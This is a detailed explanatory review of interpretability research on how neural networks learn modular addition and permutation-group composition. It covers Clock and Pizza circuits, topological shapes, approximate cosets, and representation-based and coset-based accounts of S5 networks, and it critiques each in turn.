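Peaks provide little information about deeper layers, where neurons are often no longer simple. To study these layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the holes in each cloud using Betti numbers, which give the number of separate pieces, loops that cannot be shrunk to a point, and enclosed cavities.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
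| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A finite set of points has no loops of its own, so the researchers used persistent homology. This method grows a ball around every point and tracks how the balls merge. Accidental gaps close quickly, while a real hole stays open over a wide range of ball sizes.

The experiments covered networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 seeds for each. In the first layer, MLP-Add, Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 mostly formed discs, and MLP-Concat formed a torus. From the second layer on, the discs either remained or became circles, which match the circle of possible answers. MLP-Concat changed directly from a torus to a circle. The two attention types had nearly the same counts of each shape at every depth, although Attention 1.0 had fewer discs in its later layers.

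The holes help to explain why MLP-Concat reaches the circle of answers faster. A torus already has loops that one nonlinear step can turn into that circle. A disc has no such loops, so the network has to open a hole in the middle, where the nearly opposite pairs lie.

Persistent homology also found some discs in the logits. The researchers checked several by hand, and each was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect. The Pizza formula predicts such rings because its extra factor never quite reaches zero when n is odd.

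### Does the Clock arise naturally?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, in the sense of attention preparing the angle sum for the neurons, does not arise naturally in these networks. Their theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes simple neurons and so excludes waves in a + b. The support comes from measurements by McCracken and colleagues, who found that simple waves fit the first-layer preactivations well in every architecture they trained, whereas waves in a + b appeared in transformers from the second layer on.

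Finding products of waves after the MLP layer is no evidence that attention computed them, because ReLU creates such products even when the preactivation is simple. Nanda and colleagues described their neurons with formulas that include these products, but they fitted the formulas to activations after ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the ReLU step in Pizza networks, where Zhong and colleagues had confirmed only by trying all inputs that the MLP layer doubles the frequency. It treats the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies the value of a curve at its own phase and the output weights add these values up.

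However, the appendix of the ICLR study reports that a few first-layer neurons in Attention 1.0 combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b of the same frequency. The researchers attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer, which starts the multiplication but cannot complete it for all neurons. An abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. On this account, a first layer made up of Clock neurons does not arise naturally.

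Zhong and colleagues had also located the difference in the attention output. The disc appears one step later, in the preactivations of the MLP neurons, which are weighted sums of that output. If the preactivations contain almost no wave in a + b, the neurons are not using one, but the attention output could still contain one in a direction to which the neurons do not respond. A skip connection also carries the attention output past the MLP layer, so the wave could reach the logits without passing through a neuron. Inferring the attention output from the preactivations therefore requires showing that the neurons respond to every relevant direction and that the skip connection adds nothing important. Measuring the attention output directly would avoid both assumptions. Until that is done, simple preactivations do not refute the report by Nanda and colleagues that two attention heads compute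 approximate products.

### What the older measures detect

Zhong and colleagues sorted networks with two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity on all 59³ combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, whereas the original work sampled 100. They found MLP-Add and MLP-Concat at opposite extremes on both measures, with the attention networks between them. They interpret the measures as detecting whether a neuron's two phases differ.

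The product formula supports this. When the phases are equal, the whole cluster becomes inactive at the same difference between a and b, so the logits depend on that difference and distance irrelevance is low. When the phases are independent, this dependence averages out. Neither case requires attention to perform multiplication, and MLP-Concat, which scores as the most Clock-like of the four, has no attention.

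Attention 1.0 networks range widely between the extremes, depending on how well their frequencies complement one another and how far their neurons' centres of activation lie from the diagonal. Neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity always separates them from Attention 0.0 networks, but the two types differ on average, with MMDs of 0.21 and 0.77 respectively. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the statement in the same appendix that the attention types are "very close to each other under all metrics".

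The appendix also states that the attention networks are far from vector addition, but the main text calls their first-layer shape a vector-addition disc. Scale may explain part of the conflict. If MLP-Add networks all score almost the same, a small difference from their scores counts as large.

Zhong and colleagues explicitly defined the Pizza by its pattern of logits, not by the circuit that produces it. They also proved a lemma close to the disc theorem, showing that any combination of the four waves that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos((θa − θb)/2). Their measures detect a real difference in the logits, but the later work explains it more simply as a gradual change in phases, which removes the reason for interpreting it as a switch between two algorithms.

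### Two ways to end the dispute

McCracken and colleagues reconcile two networks, the Clock and the Pizza, by describing them more coarsely. They compare the pair to two versions of a search program, one built on a linked list and the other on a queue. The machine code differs, but both versions carry out the same search. Reconciling networks this way leaves their low-level differences in place, so anyone who studies them at that level still needs two explanations.

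The other way is to find that the networks were already alike at the level where they had seemed to differ. The evidence mostly supports this for the first layers of Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0. Both have discs with nearly equal phases, a similarity that can be described without changing level. However, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, still presents the two as evidence that networks solve the task with more than one algorithm.

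For MLP-Concat, only the coarser description works. The torus and the disc are different shapes and lead to different weaknesses. To unite them, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four architectures compute the same map from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, but through different intermediate shapes. They suggest that universality may mean networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. This is too permissive as stated, because a line segment and a single point are also linear projections of a torus. The claim is informative only if the projection is specified, as it is in the disc theorem.

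A correct description of the shape leaves out which frequencies a network uses, and two networks that both have discs can be vulnerable to different attacks because their frequencies differ. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* tests small changes to the embeddings that are designed to make a network answer wrongly. The successful changes concentrate on the frequencies the network uses, and how well an attack on one network works on another depends on how many frequencies they share.

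### Beyond 59 numbers

The main evidence for the disc and the torus comes from one task with one modulus. The algebra holds for other values of n, but it does not show which phases the neurons will learn. Studies with other moduli have found related shapes in other parts of the network. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained an MLP on addition modulo 97 and found its embeddings and output weights arranged in circles. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and Wang (2026) applied persistent homology to the embeddings of networks trained with several primes, and saw pronounced loops appear when the networks began to generalise. Neither study tested whether the clusters between embedding and output form a disc or a torus.

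Groups of neurons with a common frequency also exist in at least one language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama, Meta's open model, answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Six of its neurons have waves that repeat every five numbers. Added together, their outputs point roughly toward the correct sum modulo 5, which no single neuron has to do alone. The interpretability company Goodfire describes the same mechanism in *a geometric calculator*, and reports that neurons separate cleanly by the circle they read from and write to. Some handle remainders modulo 2 and others handle remainders modulo 5. The same neurons respond in very similar patterns across four tasks.

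## What does the whole network compute, and does that description hold across seeds and settings?

A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. For example, a remainder of 1 after division by 2 leaves five possible digits, and a remainder of 3 after division by 5 leaves only 3 and 8, so a number with both remainders must end in 3. Each cluster in a modular-addition network similarly narrows down the answer, and the network has to combine them. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do this in the same way whatever their seed, depth or architecture.

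### From remainders to approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem is the general rule behind the example. If n is a product of whole numbers, no two of which have a common factor, then the remainders after division by each of them determine exactly one number from 0 to n − 1. McCracken and colleagues use n = 91 = 7 × 13 and ask which number leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. (The main text of their paper misprints 13 as 3, but the appendix has it right.) From 0 to 90, thirteen numbers leave remainder 3 after division by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87), and seven leave remainder 10 after division by 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88). Only 10 is on both lists.

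Each list is a coset, meaning all the numbers from 0 to n − 1 that leave the same remainder when divided by some divisor of n. With cosets, one large addition becomes two small ones. For example, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be computed from remainders modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the remainders are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10, which matches 50 + 51 − 91.

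A neuron can pick out a coset with a wave. With n = 66 and frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 share a position on the wave. If the wave peaks at 0, its value is 1 on the coset {0, 6, 12, ..., 60}, 0.5 on the two cosets next to it, and negative on the other three.

The modulus 67 is prime, so it has no useful cosets. A wave of frequency 11 nevertheless treats 0, 6 and 12 as almost the same number, with values of 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers an approximate coset. It has a centre c and extends in both directions in steps of d, the step size used in remapping:

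{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT) replaces cosets with approximate cosets. In this algorithm, a network has on the order of log n random frequencies. The neurons at each frequency have phases that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the output layer intersects them.

One example is the Pizza network from *The Clock and the Pizza*, which has n = 59 and main frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 40 + 30, the answer is 11.

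| Frequency | Step, in either direction | Candidates within two steps of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51 |
| 44 | 4 | 3, 7, **11**, 15, 19 |

Only 11 appears in every row. But the two-step cut-off is arbitrary, and the network doesn't use one. Each wave is positive for 29 of the 59 candidates, and nine candidates get a positive score from all three waves. The network adds the scores instead of eliminating candidates, so "intersecting" is a matter of degree. If the waves are equally strong, 11 scores 3 and the next-highest candidates, 31 and 50, score 1.94.

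A neuron can help produce the right answer without receiving the sum as input. Suppose a neuron of frequency 17 responds most strongly to a = 33 and b = 30. Its output weight is highest for the answer 33 + 30 − 59 = 4. For the inputs 40 and 30, a is one step of 7 away from the neuron's peak, so the neuron still responds strongly. The right answer, 11, is also one step away from 4. In general, if a and b are each a few steps from the neuron's peak, the right answer is at most the sum of those steps away from the answer with the highest output weight.

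### How many frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many clusters a network needs by modelling the score of each candidate k as a sum of m waves with random frequencies and equal strength:

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies

The right answer scores m. Every wrong answer falls short of it by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

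Suppose ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, which means a 50% chance of a gap of at least 0.1. The term with ρ is then zero and the denominator is 2.45. For n = 59, the numerator is 8.16, so m must be more than 3.33, and four frequencies are enough. For n = 5,900, m must be more than 7.10, so the network needs eight. Making n a hundred times larger only doubles the number of frequencies. Raising the probability to 99% for n = 59 increases the number from four to seven.

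The growth is slow because a wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if the two are close to a whole number of turns apart at every frequency. Each additional frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, while a larger n only adds more wrong answers for which it could happen.

The proof is heuristic. It replaces the cosine with an approximation that McCracken and colleagues call "quite bad" for candidates far from a whole turn. It also does not establish how many neurons each frequency needs.

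McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained MLPs with n between 3 and 4,999 and in trained transformers with n between 7 and 4,013, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well, as predicted. However, the learning rate, weight decay and layer width changed along with n, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of n. In a separate experiment with widths from 128 to about 8,000 neurons, the count still grew at most logarithmically, and wider networks used fewer frequencies.

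### One sum at every level

The formula for h(k) starts from the combined output of each cluster. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* works out how individual neurons produce such an output. Its networks add numbers modulo 23 and have one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Its analysis replaces ReLU with squaring, which lets us follow one sum, 3 + 5 = 8, from the neurons to the logits.

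For frequency k, let ω = 2πk/23. A neuron with input phase φ has an output phase of 2φ, so for inputs x and y and candidate answer j,

activation = (cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))²

output weight = cos(ωj + 2φ)

A square is never negative, so a neuron always supports the same candidates, and the inputs only affect how strongly it supports them. The table shows three neurons of frequency 1 for x = 3 and y = 5.

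| Input phase | Activation | Candidate it supports most | Contribution to the logit of 8 | Contribution to the logit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.785 | 0 | −0.453 | 0.785 |
| 60° | 1.077 | 15 | −0.451 | −0.539 |
| 120° | 3.701 | 8 | 3.686 | −1.851 |
| Average | | | 0.927 | −0.535 |

Each neuron is biased towards its own candidates. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the way these biases cancel as majority voting, but here two of the three neurons lower the score of the correct answer, 8. It still has the highest score because the neuron that raises it has by far the highest activation.

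Multiplying activation and output weight gives each neuron's contribution:

(1 + cos ω(x − y)) · [½cos ω(x + y − j) + cos(ωj + 2φ) + ½cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

As in Gromov's network, the terms that still contain φ cancel when the phases are evenly spaced, and the three phases in the table are already enough for this. The average contribution of a frequency group is therefore

½(1 + cos ω(x − y)) · cos ω(x + y − j)

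At frequency 1, this gives 0.927 to the right answer, 8, and 0.893 to its neighbours, 7 and 9. The group identifies an approximate coset around 8 but cannot separate its members. The factor in front is the square of the Pizza's extra factor. It appears because each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, which is the condition that produces a disc.

To see what the whole network does, it helps to expand the group's formula:

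½cos ω(x + y − j) + ¼cos ω(2x − j) + ¼cos ω(2y − j)

Adding any of these cosines over all 11 frequencies gives 11 if j matches the number it is compared with and −½ if it does not. The logits follow directly:

- For j = 8, which is x + y: 5.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 5.25
- For j = 6, which is 2x: −0.25 + 2.75 − 0.125 = 2.375
- For j = 10, which is 2y: also 2.375
- For every other candidate: −0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = −0.5

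*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves a general formula that gives the same numbers. If p is the modulus and the overall scale is 1, the logits are ½(−1 + p/2) for the right answer, ½(−1 + p/4) for the two false peaks and −½ elsewhere. With p = 23 these are 5.25, 2.375 and −0.5. The paper calls the result a flawed indicator function, because a perfect one would give all the wrong answers the same logit. At this scale, the network assigns a probability of about 85% to the right answer, 8. Doubling all the logits raises this to 99.3%, so training can make the false peaks harmless by enlarging the weights.

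The aCRT formula for h(k) has no false peaks, so this description of the whole network doesn't show which wrong answers score highest. If the two input phases were independent, as they can be in MLP-Concat, the same calculation would give 5.5 for the right answer and −0.25 for every other candidate. Both networks fit the aCRT, but we need a description of the clusters to predict that 6 and 10 will be the highest-scoring wrong answers in only one of them.

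The analysis uses squaring, while the trained network uses ReLU, but an experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* suggests that the difference hardly matters. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons when the phases are balanced, so only the symmetric part, which is the same for x and −x, should be needed. The experiment replaced ReLU in a trained network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential function, which all have a symmetric part. It fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x and x³, which have none. The account of the whole network correctly predicts which replacements will work, even though each replacement changes what every neuron computes.

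### Replacing neurons with waves

McCracken and colleagues claim that MLPs and transformers "universally implement" the aCRT. They tested this mainly by fitting a wave to each neuron, replacing the neuron with the wave and checking the network's accuracy. They trained networks with one to four layers at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten seeds for each combination. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got every sum right after the replacement.

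MLPs of every depth passed in most settings. The first layer needed only simple neurons. In later layers, each neuron was replaced by a sum of waves in a and in b, using only the frequencies present in the first layer.

In transformers, replacing neurons with simple waves worked only for the first layer. In later layers it lowered the accuracy, because some of those neurons contain waves in a + b. When McCracken and colleagues added these waves to the formula, most settings passed again. In transformers with two MLP layers, simple waves fit nearly all second-layer neurons best only in a small range of settings.

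MLPs have exceptions too. In about a quarter of the MLPs trained with n = 91, some neurons combine several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. McCracken and colleagues call them fine-tuning neurons. In the network they examined, deleting a whole cluster of four of these neurons hardly affected accuracy.

The same networks help explain why many embeddings form complicated curves instead of circles, which *The Clock and the Pizza* reported but did not explain. In one MLP with n = 91, the two strongest directions in the embedding both have frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Plotting a direction of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gives a looping curve. The complicated curves come from combining two clusters in one plot.

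A replacement can make a network highly accurate without describing what the original network computes. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs with n = 97 and deliberately gave some training examples wrong answers. When 30% of the examples were wrong, the networks got only 0.40% of new sums right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised this to 95.8%. The waves were clearly present in the weights, but the idealised network corrected many of the trained network's errors instead of reproducing its behaviour. To rule this out, researchers need to check that the replacement reproduces the original logits, including any mistakes. This is less of a concern for McCracken and colleagues, whose networks already got every sum right, but accuracy alone would not show whether the replacement had improved their logits.

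### What changes with the seed and the architecture

The aCRT does not specify which frequencies a network learns, because these depend on the random starting weights and so change with the seed. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, all frequencies are present in a neuron's starting weights and compete during training. The one that comes to dominate usually starts out strong, with an output phase already close to twice its input phase. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives a similar competition from the statistics of the training examples and finds that weight decay shrinks a neuron towards zero if none of its frequencies grows fast enough.

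Architecture affects how many frequencies survive. In one-hot MLPs, adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number from ⌊n/2⌋ to a handful. McCracken and colleagues saw this drop at every modulus from 59 to 66. The cause is still unknown, but neurons may stop being independent. The theory of competing frequencies treats the competition within each neuron as separate. This is reasonable when each neuron has its own weights for every input number, but neurons that read from a shared embedding affect one another through it.

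Deeper networks use fewer frequencies than shallow ones but still achieve lower loss and larger margins, so having few frequencies does not seem to hurt them. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that later layers repeat the first layer's coset computation and so correct its errors, as an error-correcting code does.

### Do networks prefer exact cosets?

If networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, we might expect them to use exact cosets when these exist, such as when n = 66 = 2 × 3 × 11. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with one or four hidden layers, and all architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. MLPs also needed far fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33 than for others.

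Across 100,000 seeds, MLPs trained with the composite modulus n = 91 = 7 × 13 learned all frequencies about equally often, just as they did with the prime modulus 89. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports a similar result for n = 15 = 3 × 5, where each frequency had nearly the same number of neurons.

McCracken and colleagues interpret the preference at n = 66 as strong evidence that networks tend to behave like the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and the lack of one at n = 91 as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. The aCRT is compatible with both results, but predicting both would require a further assumption about when exact cosets are useful. The size of the factors may matter. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 33 has only two positions and one of frequency 22 has three, so a few neurons can cover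 them all, whereas with n = 91 every wave has at least seven.

### Is the aCRT too flexible to be wrong?

Some parts of the theory would fit almost any network. Under the definition of an approximate coset, k₁ and k₂ can be as large as n, so an approximate coset can include every number. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. For later layers, the theorem guarantees only linear combinations of approximate cosets, and any pattern over the n numbers is such a combination.

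Even a network without waves can satisfy the definition. The following network, written by hand for illustration, adds modulo 59 with three neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 58)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 59)

r = h₁ − 59h₂ + 59h₃

logit(c) = c · r − c²/2

For 40 + 30, the activations are 70, 12 and 11, so r = 70 − 708 + 649 = 11. The highest logit is 60.5, for 11, followed by 60 for both 10 and 12. The network adds the two numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. When b is 30, h₂ is active for every a from 29 to 58, which counts as an approximate coset with steps of 1. So finding neurons that are active on approximate cosets is not enough to show that a network uses the aCRT.

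This network does not use it, because all its neurons have the same step size and there is nothing to intersect. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives another such solution, which needs only two sine neurons and a single frequency. If training regularly produced either solution, the claim of universality would be false. McCracken and colleagues report that single-frequency networks do occur, but rarely and only at extreme settings, and that they have poor margins. The hand-written network also has a poor margin, 0.5 when some of its logits exceed 1,600. The evidence therefore supports a claim about what training usually finds, which is weaker than "universally" suggests.

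A more serious problem is that McCracken and colleagues define the aCRT as using on the order of log n frequencies, but one-hot MLPs with one hidden layer use ⌊n/2⌋. These networks are exceptions to the aCRT unless the logarithmic count is dropped from its definition, and then the aCRT no longer predicts how many frequencies a network will have. A more defensible version defines the algorithm as adding evidence from approximate cosets and treats the number of frequencies as a separate property that depends on the architecture.

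The aCRT is a stronger claim than that neurons learn sinusoids, because it also describes how the sinusoids work together. It predicts that networks should avoid combining frequencies that support the same wrong answers, and they do. With n = 91, networks that have frequency 2 are less likely to have frequency 1 or 4. A wrong answer 46 places from the right one scores 1.99 out of 2 on frequencies 2 and 4, nearly as high as the right answer, but only 0.35 on frequencies 2 and 25. The aCRT also predicts that adding 2 to both inputs should move each cluster's preferred answers by 4, which McCracken and colleagues found to be approximately true.

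However, both predictions also follow from the older account by Nanda and colleagues, in which the logits are sums of waves in a + b − c. The advantage of cosets is clearer when the neurons are not sinusoids. In the networks that Swaroop trained on correct examples, each neuron has a main frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, as in a simple neuron. But the input weights are close to square waves, with one high value, one low value and little in between. A square wave divides the numbers into those inside a run and those outside it, so approximate cosets describe these weights well, whereas cosines get their shape wrong. Replacing the weights with ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output lowered average accuracy only from 99.98% to 99.92%.

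The difference in shape has a limited effect, since ideal cosines did equally well in the same test. However, the coset description still holds after a change that makes the sinusoid description fail. It can also be applied to permutation groups, where researchers have found circuits based on exact cosets.

### When the learning rule changes

*Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, changes the learning rule itself rather than the seed, depth or weight decay. The study uses MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and n = 31. Its reference rule combines backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, with Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of each update.

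A network trained with the reference rule needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies to recover 95% of its accuracy, while one trained with deep feedback control needed 9.3. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the output towards the right answer during training, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

The larger effect was on how many neurons the networks used. The researchers also modified the reference rule so that every neuron in the first layer received a learning signal of the same size. This increased the effective number of neurons in that layer, measured by how evenly the outgoing weights were distributed, from about 154 to 254 of 256. It also made the networks depend on more frequencies. With only their eight strongest frequencies, reference networks got 97% of new sums right, while modified networks got 86%.

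*Grokking Can Be Steered* concludes that all the training rules that generalise produce the same algorithm. A formula made only of waves in a + b − c gave the right answer for every held-out sum, for the reference networks and those with equal learning signals. Networks trained with different rules were also about as similar as those trained with the same rule and different seeds. But the waves explained only 57% of the variation in the reference networks' logits and 42% in the networks with equal learning signals. The remaining variation differed between seeds, which is evidence against a second shared algorithm, but its source is still unexplained.

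By these tests, the network with additional frequencies still fits the aCRT, because it identifies the answer by adding waves that are all high at the correct answer. The counts come from a single modulus, so they don't establish whether the number of frequencies still grows logarithmically with n. If the number needed under deep feedback control grew in proportion to n, the logarithmic growth would depend on the usual learning rule as well as the architecture.

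Networks with the same algorithm can also respond differently to pruning and retraining. The reference networks stayed above 90% accuracy until the researchers had removed 62% of the first-layer neurons, starting with the least used. The networks with equal learning signals could lose only 20%, but they coped better when the researchers removed neurons at random. When retrained to subtract, the reference networks needed 640 rounds of training and the others needed 1,540, slightly more than a network starting from scratch. Much of the reference networks' advantage came from neurons they had barely used for addition, and a description of the algorithm leaves those neurons out.

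## Does the shared structure extend from addition to other group operations?

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to produce a member of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (xy)z = x(yz). One member, the identity, must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59, called the cyclic group C59. If networks learned the shared structure only for cyclic groups, it might be a peculiarity of numbers arranged in a circle.

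The shuffles, or permutations, of a row of cards also form a group. Three cards have six permutations, including the one that leaves every card in place, and these make up the symmetric group S3. Unlike with addition, the order of two shuffles matters. Suppose x swaps the cards in slots 1 and 2, and y swaps those in slots 2 and 3. Doing y and then x, written xy, moves the first card to slot 2, while doing x and then y moves it to slot 3.

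Most of the research uses S5, the group of 120 shuffles of five cards. For each of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles x and y, a network has to pick the single shuffle equal to their composition, xy. The usual network has separate embeddings for x and y, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and 120 logits. In 2023 and 2024, three research teams each explained this network differently.

### One neuron

The explanations are easiest to compare on a single neuron. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron whose response to x depends only on which card x brings to slot 1, and whose response to y depends only on where y sends the card in slot 5.

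| Slot k | Value if x moves a card from slot k to slot 1 | Value if y moves a card from slot 5 to slot k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two values and applies ReLU. If y moves a card from slot 5 to slot 2 and x then moves it to slot 1, the values are −2 and 2, which cancel. The values cancel in every row of the table and in no other combination, so the sum is zero exactly when xy moves the card in slot 5 to slot 1. Half of the other combinations give a positive sum and half give a negative one, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. If the neuron is active, xy therefore does not make this move, but if it is inactive, xy may or may not make it. When the neuron is active, its output weights lower the logits of the 24 shuffles that make the move.

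### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed the first explanation. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For five cards, the most direct representation uses 5-by-5 matrices of zeros and ones. If x moves a card from slot k to slot j, column k of its matrix has a 1 in row j. No shuffle changes a list of five equal numbers. Such lists form one dimension, and removing it leaves a four-dimensional representation called the standard representation of S5. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not split any further. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

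In modular addition, frequencies play this part, because each one turns the numbers into rotations.

In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings turn x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy). The output layer then scores each candidate z:

score(z) = trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which is the result when z = xy. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

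On this account, the example neuron holds part of a matrix. If x moves the card in slot k to slot 1, the top row of the grid for x has its 1 in column k. The neuron's response to x is the sum of that row's entries, weighted by 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. These weights add up to zero, so the removed direction doesn't affect the response, and the neuron belongs entirely to the standard representation.

In the main S5 network, 119 neurons belonged to the standard representation, seven to the sign representation, and two were never active. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the activations almost exactly. But their account of how ReLU neurons multiply covers only one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers. In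 the standard neurons, the product ρ(xy) accounted for 11.3% of the variation in activation, although removing it ruined the network's performance.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same family of mechanisms every time, though the representations varied. Across 50 S5 networks, the most common outcome was two representations, usually the sign and the standard, but some networks learned different ones or more than two. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share principles, and contradicts strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits. The seed affects which representations a network learns, much as it affects which frequencies a network learns in modular addition.

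S5 has a second four-dimensional representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign. The researchers were puzzled that networks learned it less often than the standard one, even though it performs better for a given size of weights.

### Sorting shuffles into cosets

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. It uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave slot 5 alone. Following each of these with the same extra shuffle gives a coset, for example all the shuffles that move a card from slot 5 to slot 1. These shuffles share a card's destination, much as the members of a coset in modular addition share a remainder.

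The example neuron's response to y is constant on cosets of this kind, and its response to x is constant on cosets whose members bring the same card to slot 1. According to the coset account, the neuron tests whether xy belongs to one particular coset, without using matrices. There are 25 pairs of starting and final slots, and knowing which pairs apply to a shuffle is enough to identify it.

The team noticed the pattern when they plotted one neuron's preactivations and saw only a few distinct values. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they tried all of them on every neuron. For each subgroup, they divided the variation within its cosets by the neuron's total variation. In more than 99.2% of neurons, at least one subgroup gave a ratio below 1, and in the vast majority the ratio was below one millionth. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5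 networks.

Stander and colleagues also showed why the earlier evidence was inconclusive. They proved that counting the cosets that xy and a candidate z have in common produces scores that correlate with the traces. In the 5-by-5 grids, for example, the trace of the grid for xyz⁻¹ is the number of cards that xy and z send to the same slot. A network can therefore produce the predicted logits without multiplying any matrices. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

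McCracken and colleagues describe this result as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. That goes too far, because evidence can fit a second explanation without making the first one false. The evidence for the coset account also had a gap. Stander and colleagues supported that account by changing the networks in targeted ways, such as replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lowered the loss. A later team made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53, where there are no useful subgroups because 53 is prime, and the results moved in the same direction.

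### Vectors that trade places

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons fit together.

Their explanation is based on ρ-sets. For a representation ρ, a ρ-set is a collection of vectors that the matrices of ρ only rearrange. The corners of an equilateral triangle are an example, since the triangle's rotations and reflections represent S3 and always move corners onto corners. For the standard representation of S4, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each slot.

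Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a third vector a:

response to x = b · ρ(x)a

response to y = −a · ρ(y)b′

output weight for z = −b · ρ(z)b′

These formulas reproduce the example neuron when b is the vector for slot 1, b′ is the vector for slot 5, and a is the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The neuron's output weight is −0.8 for shuffles that move a card from slot 5 to slot 1 and 0.2 for all others.

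This explains both earlier teams' findings. The responses come from the matrices of one representation, and they are constant on cosets because many shuffles move b′ to the same place. Neither property implies the other. The values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would also be constant on cosets, but they do not sum to zero, so they fall outside the standard representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a response with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

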